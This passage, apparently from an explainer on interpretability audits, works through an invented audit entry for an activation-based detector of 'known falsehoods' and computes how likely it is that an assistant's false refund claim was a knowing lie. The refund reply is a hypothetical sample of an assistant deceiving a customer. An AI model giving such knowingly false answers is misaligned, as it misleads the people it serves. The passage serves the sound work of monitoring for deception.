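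The entry below, for the refund reply, uses invented numbers. The detector targets known falsehoods, here meaning false answers to questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie.

| Part of the entry | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Output | "Your refund went out yesterday." The accounts show no refund. Score 7.4, threshold 6.0. |
| Construction | Difference of means at layer 18 of model version 3.1, averaged over the reply. Trained on 400 known falsehoods and 400 true answers to the same questions. |
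| Test results | Flags 180 of 200 new known falsehoods and 500 of 50,000 ordinary replies. |
| Controls | AUROC of 0.95 for the detector, 0.70 for word counts and 0.51 with shuffled labels. With eight other prompt framings, the detector's AUROC is 0.86 to 0.95. |
| Known false alarms | Flags 60% of sarcastic replies, 35% of fiction and 8% of honest mistakes. |
| Interventions | Removing the direction corrects 14 of 100 known falsehoods. Removing random directions with equal side effects corrects 1 to 3. For the refund reply, removing the direction changes its probability from 0.31 to 0.30. |
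| Permitted conclusion | The assistant gave a false refund date. Along this direction, its activations resemble those of known falsehoods more than those of true answers. The chance that the reply is a known falsehood is about 37%. The tests do not show an intention to deceive or a clear effect of the direction on this reply. |

The auditor already knows that the refund reply is false, so the right comparison is with honest mistakes rather than ordinary replies, most of which are true. The detector flags 90 per cent of known falsehoods and 8 per cent of honest mistakes, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. Suppose earlier reviews found that one false reply in 20 was a known falsehood and the rest were honest mistakes. The flag then raises the odds that the refund reply is a known falsehood from 1:19 to about 11:19, a probability of 37 per cent. If the auditor used the ratio of 90 from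 ordinary replies, the probability would come out at 83 per cent.
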